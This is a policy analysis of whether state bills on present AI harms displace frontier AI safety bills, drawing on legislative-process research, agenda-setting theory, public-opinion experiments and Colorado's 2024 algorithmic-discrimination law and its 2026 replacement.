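In *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, Brown and Garlick found that state legislatures with shorter sessions passed a larger share of the bills that reached their second chamber, even though they had less time. They studied 186,453 bills from 44 states between 2009 and 2018. On average, 73.4% of bills that had passed one chamber also passed the second. The rate was about 11 percentage points lower in states with sessions one standard deviation longer than average than in states with sessions one standard deviation shorter than average.

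Legislators who are short of time may check the other chamber's bills less carefully. Between 2012 and 2021, Utah's legislature had 33 working days per regular session and passed an average of 462 bills in each, or 14 per day. The median bill that passed spent 6.7 minutes on the floor of its first chamber and 4.7 minutes on the floor of the second, including voting time. Utah's senate rules require two separate votes on a bill, but only 54% of the bills that passed received both.

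Utah's legislators responded to a shortage of time by spending less of it on each bill. This is evidence against a simple model of displacement, in which each bill needs a fixed amount of time and those at the back of the queue die. A frontier bill that had passed one chamber in Utah might pass the other quickly, with few members reading it closely. But Brown and Garlick's figures cover only bills that have already passed one chamber. A shortage of time could still kill bills earlier, in committee or while they wait for a first floor vote.

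### Committee hearings and the budget

Colorado's constitution guarantees bills a committee vote, which voters added in 1988 through the GAVEL ("Give a Vote to Every Legislator") Amendment. Nebraska also gives every bill a public hearing. In these states, a chatbot bill can't prevent a frontier bill from getting a hearing, but it can shorten that hearing.

The results of Colorado's 2026 session suggest that few bills there die simply because time runs out. Legislators passed 450 bills, according to Colorado Politics' *Session wrap-up* (2026). The Colorado Broadcasters Association reports that 164 were "postponed indefinitely", the formal way to kill a bill in Colorado. That leaves about a dozen of the 626 bills that ended some other way. The number that died for lack of time could be higher, since a committee might postpone a bill because the session was nearly over or because of the budget,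 which the association described as one of the tightest in recent years.

In most states a committee chair can decline to schedule a bill, so a specialist technology committee with a full calendar can meet all three conditions for displacement. According to CapRadio, staff in California analyze each bill in committee and again when it reaches the floor, and a spokesman for the state library said that not all bills get adequate attention when there are many.

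Committees can also hear many bills in a short time. Senator Tom Umberg, who chaired California's Senate Judiciary Committee, told CalMatters that the committee once heard 64 bills in a single hearing. He credited the staff but said the process "often doesn't do justice" to making effective policy. As in Utah, bills kept moving but got less scrutiny. In 2025, the Assembly privacy committee handled both SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 53, and both became law.

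Thin scrutiny could still hurt a frontier bill more than a deepfake bill. Most legislators can quickly grasp why someone would ban fake nude images. A safety plan for a model that might help build a biological weapon takes longer to explain, and a member who hasn't had time to understand it may vote no or ask for a delay. Crowding could therefore hurt frontier bills even when they get a slot. This is a reasonable guess, but neither CalMatters nor CapRadio compares bills by difficulty.

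Fiscal committees are also selective, as California's suspense file shows, but bills there compete mostly for money. A frontier bill that would create a new state office competes with school funding and health care. A present-harm bill that only requires companies to label their chatbots may cost the state almost nothing, so it would hardly affect the frontier bill's chances. The two kinds of bill compete directly only if both need public money, such as for staff in the same attorney general's office.

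### Floor time at the end of the session

According to Erickson, all legislatures face a crunch at the end of the session, whether they meet for 60 days or more than six months. Controversial bills take time to negotiate, so they tend to arrive late and at the same time. On May 4, 2026, nine days before Colorado's session ended, 228 of the 619 bills introduced by then were still unresolved (Colorado Politics, *Colorado legislature enters final 10 days with hundreds of bills still unresolved*, 2026). One of them was SB 189, the rewrite of Colorado's AI law.

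At this point opponents can fight bills by causing delays. In Colorado a member can ask for a bill to be read aloud in full, which holds up everything behind it. The Denver Gazette (2024) describes rules that made this tactic harder. A House member who makes the request must stay on the floor during the reading, apart from five-minute breaks, and the majority leader can set the bill aside and move on to another.

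Floor time therefore goes mostly to contested bills. A chatbot bill with support from both parties might take only a few minutes and barely affect the frontier bill's chances. A contested bill that leaders badly want to pass is more likely to displace it. That could be an algorithmic discrimination bill that business groups oppose, or a bill on housing or guns.

All three conditions for displacement can also hold in the last days of a session. The calendar is full, every bill needs floor time, and leaders decide which go first. Leaders may well prefer a child-safety bill, which is easy to explain to voters, to a bill about catastrophic risk. But most of the bills competing for floor time have nothing to do with AI, so a frontier bill that loses its place will usually lose it to one of those. Even if all 38 of the Colorado bills that CAID counts as mainly about AI had belonged to the 2026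 session, they would have been only 6% of the bills introduced.

### What studies of chamber rules have found

The College of New Jersey poster uses the largest dataset on introduction limits. Leary and colleagues coded how far each of 1,058,684 bills from all 50 states got between 2009 and 2018, on a scale of 23 stages. In states with introduction limits, fewer bills died before reaching the floor and more became law. The reverse was true in states where the majority party controls the legislative calendar.

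The poster deserves less weight than the size of its dataset suggests. Its text gives the direction of each difference but not the size, and leaves unclear whether the comparison accounts for other differences between states. Colorado, for example, has both a strict bill limit and a guaranteed committee vote, and either could explain why so many of its bills reach the floor.

Brown and Garlick, who drew on the same coding project, found that the share of bills passing the second chamber was 8.4 to 10.5 percentage points higher in states with bill limits, after allowing for session length, staffing, party control and the number of bills. They were studying how the two chambers check each other and included limits only as a control variable. They also recorded only whether a state had a limit, so Colorado's limit of 5 counts the same as the 65 they list for California's senators. Garlick worked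 on both studies, so they aren't independent evidence.

A higher passage rate could just mean, as Brown and Garlick suggest, that legislators who can introduce only a few bills stop introducing ones they never expected to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislator introduces ten bills, five serious and five meant only to make a point. Three of the serious bills become law, so the passage rate is 30%. If a limit of five bills makes the legislator drop the ones meant only to make a point, the rate rises to 60%, even though the serious bills are no more likely to pass than before.

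The effect on a frontier bill depends on which group it belongs to. In a state where leaders are open to AI regulation, it may be one of the serious bills and keep its place. In a state where it has no hope of passing, the limit may remove it. The state would then have one fewer failed frontier bill on record, although its chance of getting a frontier law was close to zero either way.

Control of the calendar may matter more than the number of bills. Crosson (2019), in *Stalemate in the States*, studied state legislatures from 1995 to 2014, measuring policy change by how many bills passed and how far states complied with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal health law. Policy changed less where majority-party leaders could set the voting calendar, even among states with similar levels of polarization. Leaders with this power can block a bill by never calling a vote on it, even if most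 members would support it.

Crosson's result makes it harder to tell why a bill died on the calendar. A frontier bill that never gets a vote may seem to have been crowded out when the majority leader actually blocked it, either out of dislike or as a favor to a company that disliked it. One way to tell is to check what the same leader did with other late bills. If uncontroversial bills on other subjects also failed to get votes, the calendar was probably full, but if only the frontier bill failed to get one, time was probably not the reason.

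*When Process Becomes Power*, a working paper by Howard and Provins (2026), examines who benefits from chamber rules. They coded 28 rules and compared them with Bucchianeri and colleagues' effectiveness scores, using 676 observations from 1993 to 2017, each covering one state chamber in one session. Majority members tended to be more effective at every stage under rules that favor their party, such as those that let it deny a bill a hearing, and the link was strongest in committee.

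The researchers put introduction limits in a group of 14 "equalizing" rules, along with deadlines and limits on speaking time. They expected these rules to narrow the gap between the parties, since they apply to everyone. Instead, each additional rule was associated with a gap 0.06 points wider, on a scale where the average legislator scores 1. This fits a complaint from Oregon, where the Republican senator David Brock Smith called HB 4002 "a direct assault on the minority party". But the study doesn't separate introduction limits from the other 13 rules, so the wider gap could come from deadlines or something else.

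The party effect probably matters most for frontier bills that the minority party sponsors. In California and New York, Democrats sponsored the frontier laws and most of the competing AI bills, so a rule that favors the majority would have helped both.

These studies support the view that chamber rules and party leaders affect which bills survive, but they can't show whether a deepfake bill has ever displaced a frontier bill. None of them compares bills on different AI problems, and their comparisons between states use bills from 2018 or earlier.

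### Bigger bills as a way around the limits

Legislators limited to fewer bills can put more into each one. When California lowered its limit, Alex Vassar, the state library spokesman, predicted that a legislator might introduce a bill that is "a little bit bigger" and covers two separate issues. In Nebraska, Senator John Cavanaugh and others warned that colleagues would roll several proposals into one unwieldy bill, and that some parts might go undiscussed. NCSL gave the same warning in its 1996 survey about "Christmas tree" bills, to which each legislator adds something.

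A limit on how many bills each legislator can introduce could lead sponsors to combine present-harm and frontier provisions. A sponsor with one slot left might write a single bill covering companion chatbots and frontier models, as in the omnibus AI bills that some states have taken up. The frontier provisions would then share a hearing and a floor vote with provisions that are easier to support. This would help them advance, whereas separate bills might have competed for the same slot.

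The evidence that limits cause this is thin. Vassar and Cavanaugh were making predictions, and the NCSL survey described it only as a possible effect. The frontier bills that carried child-protection duties in 2026 are also inconclusive. Nebraska, which has a limit, had one of them, but so did Utah and Illinois, whose chambers were not on NCSL's 1996 list of those with limits. The sponsors may have combined the topics to win votes rather than to stay within a bill limit.

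According to Erickson, most state constitutions also require each bill to cover a single subject, partly to stop legislators from attaching unpopular provisions to popular bills. Colorado's constitution has this rule and also forbids amendments that change a bill's original purpose. A bill with a broad title on artificial intelligence might satisfy the single-subject rule while covering both chatbots and frontier models. It would be much harder to add frontier duties late in the session to a bill that began as a ban on fake nude images.

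Legislators can also respond to a bill limit by merging similar bills. Bob Hertzberg, who as Assembly speaker cut California's limit from 40 to 30 in 2002, told CalMatters that he encouraged members with the same ideas to work together. Several chatbot bills might then become one, which would free hearing time in the committee that must also hear the frontier bill.

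## Whether attention to one AI problem reduces attention to another

Attention affects which problems legislators try to solve, so a frontier bill can be neglected even when a committee has time to hear it. If constituents, reporters and lobbyists have spent the spring talking about chatbots, the committee's chair may never ask for a briefing on catastrophic risk.

Political scientists broadly agree that attention is scarce. It is less clear whether two problems involving the same technology compete for attention or draw attention to each other.

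### How attention moves between problems

John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the US government's agenda, distinguished three "streams": problems that people notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* explains that a *policy window* opens briefly when conditions in all three are right. Advocates who miss it "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". Attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution, so advocates need to have a proposal ready before the window opens.

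In Kingdon's account, bills with a finished text and a problem that people already worry about have an advantage when many AI bills arrive together. A teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot could open a policy window for a chatbot bill. A frontier bill would benefit only if its sponsor had a draft ready and could present it as an answer to the same worry. Having many bills can also hurt their chances, because a window can close when no single alternative emerges, according to a summary of Kingdon by Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners. But Kingdon also described "spillovers", in which a window on one subject makes a window on a similar subject more likely, so attention to one AI problem could also help bills on another.

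In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, holds public attention briefly and then gradually fades from view, still largely unresolved. If the public sees AI as one problem, all AI bills share the same short period of attention, and time spent on chatbot bills leaves less for frontier bills. If people instead see chatbot harms and catastrophic risks as separate problems, each has its own cycle, and interest in frontier risk could peak after interest in chatbots has faded.

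MultiState's bill count rose every year from 2023 to 2026. This is only weak evidence that public concern has held up, because government activity can lag behind it. The US government has created and reorganised agencies most often at the peak of public concern or just after it.

Political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that policymakers receive more information than they can attend to, so policy depends on which information gets their attention. In their account, policy on most subjects changes little for years and then changes abruptly when attention shifts, a pattern known as *punctuated equilibrium*. The jump in chatbot bills in 2026 looks like one of these sudden shifts.

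On this view, AI laws should come in bursts, and a burst on one AI problem could help or hurt the chances of laws on others. When a subject reaches the top of the agenda, more people get involved and they consider the problem in more ways, which could give frontier advocates a new audience. But the burst may also end before legislators move beyond the problem that started it.

### The zero-sum theory and its exceptions

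The communication scholar Jian-Hua Zhu made the strongest claim for competition in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), arguing that the public agenda has a limited carrying capacity, so any issue added to it takes attention away from others. A network newscast ran about 22 minutes and carried 12 to 15 stories. Survey respondents who could name as many important issues as they liked named no more than four or five on average. Politicians face the same limits as individuals, and a legislature also has to rank problems because its money is limited.

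Zhu turned this into an equation. With only one rival issue, it is roughly:

ΔP = b·M·Q − c·N·P

Here P is the share of the public who call an issue the country's most important problem, and ΔP is its change over a week. Q is the share who name the rival issue. M and N are the numbers of news stories about the issue and its rival in the previous week. b·M·Q is the share the issue gains from its rival through coverage, and c·N·P is the share it loses to the rival. The constants b and c measure how strongly coverage moves people.

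Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of US news and polls from June 1990 to April 1991, using three issues: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. The deficit and the war took attention from each other, as the theory predicts. But coverage of either one increased concern about the recession. Zhu's explanation was that reporters covering the deficit or the war often speculated about the damage to the economy.

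Zhu still considered competition the norm, because four of the six relationships in the model fitted it. But only two of those four were statistically significant, as were both of the relationships that went the other way. The weekly opinion figures also came from only 16 polls, with the gaps filled by interpolation. This is weak evidence for a general rule. Zhu allowed for exceptions, citing research that found news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases to be either independent or mutually reinforcing.

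Chatbots and frontier models seem more like those related diseases than like a deficit and a war. The same companies often build both, and a reporter who covers a chatbot that encouraged a suicide may well ask what a more capable model could do. The analogy suggests that attention to one problem could increase attention to the other, but it can't show how often this happens.

Zhu's test also measured the public's attention. Wood and Peake (2014) studied officials' attention instead in *The Dynamics of Foreign Policy Agenda Setting*. They proposed an "economy of attention" among foreign policy issues, which depends partly on inertia and partly on outside events. Their work is a closer model for studying legislators, although foreign crises are less closely related than two AI problems are.

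### One AI slot or a larger one

Even if the political agenda is zero-sum, present-harm bills need not take attention away from frontier bills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a governor can concentrate on ten subjects in a session and one of them is AI. If a chatbot bill fills that slot, it shuts the frontier bill out. But if a scandal over chatbots makes the governor give two of the ten slots to AI, the frontier bill could take the second one, and a subject such as housing would lose its place.

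The disagreement is therefore about where the extra attention comes from. Governors and majority leaders deal with every subject, so they can shift attention to AI from other issues. A specialist technology committee has less room to do this because most of its bills are already about technology, and a legislator who works mainly on AI is similarly limited. This makes competition for attention most likely in the committees where hearing time is also most likely to run short.

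Chatbot bills are more likely to affect frontier bills, either by crowding them out or by easing their passage, if legislators think of chatbots as an AI issue. If legislators see them as a child-safety issue instead, chatbot bills may compete with bills on social media or phones in schools and have little effect on frontier bills.

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines successful adoption as the selection of one policy idea from "competing alternatives". That definition fits two rival versions of a chatbot bill well, but a chatbot bill and a frontier bill may not be alternatives, since a legislature can pass both.

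### Whether a chatbot law makes leaders think AI is dealt with

According to Kingdon, officials sometimes feel that they have addressed a problem once they have passed a law, even when it's doubtful that the law solved it, and they move on to other subjects. A governor who has signed a chatbot law could tell voters that the state has acted on AI and see little reason to spend more effort on a frontier bill. This could hurt frontier bills for longer than a full legislative calendar would, because the calendar clears at the end of the session.

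Good evidence would be a legislator saying, after a chatbot or deepfake law had passed, that AI could now wait, but such evidence is lacking. The nearest statement, from the UK House of Lords, concerns the opposite direction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the Lords considered fears about threats to human existence exaggerated and warned that these fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. A Lords committee added that catastrophic risks were less likely but couldn't be ruled out.

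The Lords evidently thought attention was limited and ranked present harms higher, but that doesn't show that a law on present harms would have satisfied them. The lack of clearer statements isn't strong evidence against the idea, since leaders who lose interest in a subject have little reason to say so.

California's record is mixed. In 2024 Newsom signed three bills on political deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. He may have thought he had done enough on AI, or he may simply have disliked SB 1047. The chatbot bill and SB 53 both passed in the 2025 session, so neither had much time to reduce lawmakers' attention to AI before the other passed. A better test would be a frontier bill introduced a year or two after a major chatbot law, in a state that hadn't yet passed a frontier law.

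### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

The best experimental evidence on distraction is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in the treatment groups saw five news headlines with short lead texts. One group read only about existential risks from AI, another only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another only about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

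Participants then rated different outcomes of AI on three measures:

- *capability*, or whether AI could cause the outcome
- *likelihood*, or how probable the outcome was within ten years
- *impact*, or how significant it would be if it happened.

The existential-risk headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, raising their rating on a five-point scale by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If attention were zero-sum, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how that concern changed, with P-values adjusted for the number of tests.

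| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

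Six of the seven effects are positive, including the only clearly significant one. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The drop did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every kind of outcome instead of only one. The experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual opinions, though they can't rule out a small one.

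Hoes and Gilardi's study provides much less evidence about displacement of frontier bills, mainly because it tested whether stories about catastrophe reduce concern about present harms. Displacement requires stories about present harms to reduce concern about catastrophe, and the effect needn't be the same in both directions. In Zhu's data, for instance, coverage of the war raised concern about the recession, but coverage of the recession did not raise concern about the war.

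The experiments could also help show whether attention to immediate risks reduces concern about existential risks, because one group read only about immediate risks and the third study asked all participants about existential risks as well. The article plots those ratings but doesn't give an estimate of the effect in its text. The data are public, so anyone could calculate it.

The other main limit is that the participants were members of the public filling in rating scales. They could give both present harms and catastrophic risks the highest rating, but a committee has limited time to divide between bills. Reading five headlines once is also very different from being lobbied for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and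 regulatory attention. Hoes is also cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### The case for treating the two concerns as complements

Two concerns are *complements* if more attention to one brings more attention to the other, and *substitutes* if it brings less. The public record since 2023 somewhat supports the view that AI concerns are not substitutes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps, one of which is that talk of existential risk leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown.

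Existential risk received heavy news coverage in the spring of 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development and leading researchers signed a statement on extinction. Several things happened afterwards that would be surprising if this had drained attention from present harms:

- Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose.
- In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant to the group was $0.57 million over five years.
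- President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement.

In the search data, after adjusting for general interest in AI, searches about existential risk had no clear relationship with searches for ten of 14 topics and people associated with present harms. When searches about existential risk rose, searches for two of the other four also rose, and searches for the remaining two, including copyright, fell. This is a rough check because it assumes that nothing else affected both sets of searches, which is unlikely.

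One example suggests the opposite. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables about risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international and domestic processes were better places to deal with present harms. That may be right, but existential risk still took up most of the time at one prominent event.

All of this happened while interest in AI was growing quickly after the launch of ChatGPT. That growth could have raised attention to both kinds of risk without either helping the other. The record is therefore better evidence that total attention to AI grew than that concern about one kind of risk caused the growth.

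Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, once believed the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks distraction has not appeared in individual opinions or in the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since the executive order, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

These arguments mostly concern how attention to existential risk affects attention to present harms. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* is more useful here because it starts from present harms. When messages were tested on 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper argues that mobilising people around everyday concerns makes AI more politically important and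 creates "policy demand" for broader measures.

The test supports the claim about which messages work, but it does not by itself support the claim about broader measures. Parents who mobilise over chatbots may be satisfied once the state passes a chatbot law. Advocates of frontier AI laws would then have to persuade them again, about a risk that proved hard to make persuasive in the same test.

### How to measure legislators' attention

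A direct test would need records of what legislators and their staff actually spend time on. Some useful measures would be:

- minutes of committee hearing time for each bill, taken from recordings
- staff hours spent on each bill, from timesheets or interviews
- how often leaders mention each AI problem in speeches and press releases
- requests for drafting help, including those that never led to a bill.

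Drafting requests would be especially valuable because they could reveal frontier bills that a legislator considered and then dropped, but they may also be the hardest records to get. If records of staff hours are unavailable, the length of written bill analyses could serve as a rough substitute.

Researchers could then put these figures into a model like Zhu's, with hearing minutes in place of news stories and poll answers. The model would need to include time spent on subjects other than AI. If added time on chatbots came mainly from time on frontier AI, that would support displacement. If it came from time on housing or transport, and time on frontier AI held steady or rose, the total time spent on AI would have grown.

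A simple correlation could mislead, because a frightening new model might increase attention to both present-harm bills and frontier bills, making it seem that attention to one increases attention to the other. A lawsuit over a chatbot's effect on one teenager would be a better test, since it gives legislators a reason to think about chatbots but little new information about catastrophic risk. Researchers could compare how much hearing time committees spend on frontier AI before and after the lawsuit, in committees that handle chatbot bills and in committees that don't.

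An experiment would be cheaper. Researchers could show state legislators or their staff headlines about present harms and then ask them to divide a fixed number of hearing hours between AI problems and other subjects. Respondents could give more hours to one subject only by taking them from another, a tradeoff that a rating scale doesn't require. Hatz and colleagues have already surveyed local officials in the US about AI, so surveys of this kind are feasible.

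## The backlash against algorithmic-discrimination laws

Unpopular present-harm laws could also hurt frontier bills, because businesses and governors who regret one AI law may oppose the next, even when it concerns a different problem. Colorado offers the best test of this. In 2024 it passed the country's first broad law against *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact that results from using an automated system to make decisions about people. Legislators spent the next two years trying to change the law and replaced it before it took effect.

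### What Colorado's 2024 law required

The law, SB 24-205 (SB 205), covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about something like a person's job, loan, housing or health care. It put duties on *developers*, who build the systems, and on *deployers*, who use them on customers, tenants or job applicants. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

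The law would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it took certain steps. A deployer had to do the following, among other things:

- run a risk management program for the system
- complete an impact assessment and review the system every year
- tell people when the system helped to make a consequential decision about them
- let people correct wrong data and appeal an adverse decision, to a human if technically feasible
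- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

For example, a large landlord that used software to score rental applications would have had to assess the software for bias, tell applicants about it and offer rejected applicants an appeal. The software's developer would have had to give the landlord the documents needed for the assessment.

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, sponsored SB 205. He had worked with a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, on identical bills for the two states. As SB 205 neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto Maroney's version. *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), from the business news site The Sum & Substance, reports that Governor Jared Polis's administration asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force, but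 Rodriguez went ahead with the bill. It passed the Senate 28–7 and the House 41–22.

Polis, also a Democrat, signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but criticised it in an accompanying letter. He wrote that it created a "complex compliance regime" and that state-by-state rules could hold back innovation. He also objected that, unlike most anti-discrimination laws, it regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". He asked Congress for a federal law that would override state rules, including the one he had just signed. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* quotes the letter at length and compares it to a veto notice.

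Businesses were mostly unhappy too. A week after the signing, trade associations told Polis that legislators had left the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns unaddressed, according to AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). But Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill* reports that Workday, which sells human resources software, called the law "a critical first step" and hoped other states would align with it. The attorney general's office had the opposite worry from Polis and testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

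### The failed amendments and the delay

Polis, Rodriguez and the tech industry agreed to work on changes before the law was due to take effect in February 2026. A task force reported in January 2025, but its members had agreed only on minor points. They were still divided over what counted as a "substantial factor" and what the duty of care should be.

Rodriguez introduced a rewrite, SB 318, about nine days before the 2025 session ended. It would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025). The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the bill would also have delayed the most expensive requirements until 2027 and exempted companies with fewer than 100 workers, up from 50.

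These were large concessions to business, but none of the nine witnesses at the hearing supported the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) shows that five opposed it, three wanted amendments and one, from the labor federation AFL-CIO, was neutral. Rodriguez then moved to kill his own bill, and the committee agreed 5–2.

The next day, supporters of a delay tried to add the delay to SB 322, a bill making technical changes to the attorney general's office. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 law, filibustered, and SB 322 also died, according to Government Technology.

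Polis tried again in August, at a special session he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. A Senate committee rejected outright repeal 3–2, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). Rodriguez offered another rewrite, and by Sunday night he seemed to have a deal with consumer advocates and parts of the tech industry. The deal collapsed on Monday, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be when their technology leads to discrimination. Rodriguez cut his bill down to a delay of the law until June 30, 2026, and Titone took her name off it in protest. The House passed the delay 48–14, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025).

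All of this took up the legislature's time. A dispute over AI clearly killed another bill, SB 322, though it wasn't a frontier bill. In August, The Colorado Sun (2025) wrote that the special session couldn't end until legislators had settled the AI question. The dispute also occupied Rodriguez, who as majority leader has more say than most over how the Senate uses its time. A present-harm law can therefore keep taking up a legislature's time after it passes, especially if its effective date gives opponents a deadline to fight over.

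It's unclear whether this kept Colorado from passing a frontier law. The state wasn't among the five that Gluck and colleagues named as having frontier bills in 2025, but its legislators may have lacked either the time or the interest to pursue one.

### The lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the law. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describe four main arguments:

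- The law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech.
- It regulates companies outside Colorado and burdens interstate commerce.
- Its key terms are unconstitutionally vague.
- It violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24 and argued only the last of these. It claimed that the law compels discrimination, because a company liable for unequal results would adjust its system by race or sex to even them out. It also claimed that the law authorises discrimination, because the definition exempts systems whose sole purpose is to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since President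 Trump's executive order of December 2025, which criticised Colorado's law by name.

The court hasn't ruled on any of these arguments. On April 27 a judge paused the case. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the attorney general may not enforce SB 205, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's wording isn't limited to xAI.

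The lawsuit probably didn't start the rewrite that followed. Supporters told a Senate committee in early May that a working group set up by Polis had spent six months on the rewrite, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026), so the group must have begun several months before xAI sued. The suit may still have made it easier to get votes, since Colorado could hope to avoid a long fight with the federal government by replacing the law.

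### What replaced the law

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 (SB 189) on May 1, 2026, and it passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6 within nine days, according to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14. SB 189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, so SB 205 will never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) notes.

The new law regulates *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT), software that makes or materially influences consequential decisions. The comparison below draws on the official summary of SB 205 and the signed text of its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

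| | SB 205 (2024) | SB 189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Impact assessments | Deployers must complete them, run a risk program and review each system yearly | None, but companies must keep compliance records for three years |
| Notice | Deployers must tell people about AI in consequential decisions, and companies must disclose when a consumer is talking to an AI | Deployers must tell people about ADMT in consequential decisions, and a prominent public notice is enough |
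| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, and appeal to a human if technically feasible | Plain-language explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with a defense for companies that follow a recognised risk framework and correct violations | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix a violation where that is possible, unless it was knowing or repeated |

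The rewrite therefore removed most of the duties to prevent discrimination but kept most of the duties to inform people afterwards. Under SB 189, the large landlord no longer has to check its scoring software for bias. It must still tell applicants that it uses the software, explain any rejection and let them ask for a human to reconsider.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the change is smaller than it seems, because discrimination is still illegal under older laws. SB 189 divides liability for it between developer and deployer according to fault, and voids most contract terms that would shift that liability. The firm expects companies to keep testing their systems so that they can defend themselves in court. That seems reasonable for a large bank, but a company that doesn't expect to be sued has much less reason to test.

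In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, is more critical. It lists what the rewrite removed and complains that many of the industries most likely to use ADMT are exempt. Goodwin says the new law covers more financial and health care organisations than the old one. Both are partly right. SB 189 drops the old exemption for banks, although a lender can meet the notice rules through notices it already sends under federal law. Most health care providers are exempt except when they make decisions about employment or financial assistance. Insurers that follow a separate Colorado law automatically comply.

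### Similar bills in other states

In February 2025, while Colorado's task force was reporting its disagreements, legislators in other states were introducing similar bills. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, listed ten states where such bills were pending or expected: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Nebraska, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas and Virginia. He traced them to the European Union's AI Act and to a working group of state legislators that the Future of Privacy Forum ran. He showed that Virginia's bill exempted systems that "perform a narrow procedural task", a phrase that also appears in the EU law. The forum denied coordinating the bills.

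Virginia came closest to following Colorado. Its legislature passed HB 2094, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025. He argued that the bill would burden businesses and that existing laws protected consumers against discrimination.

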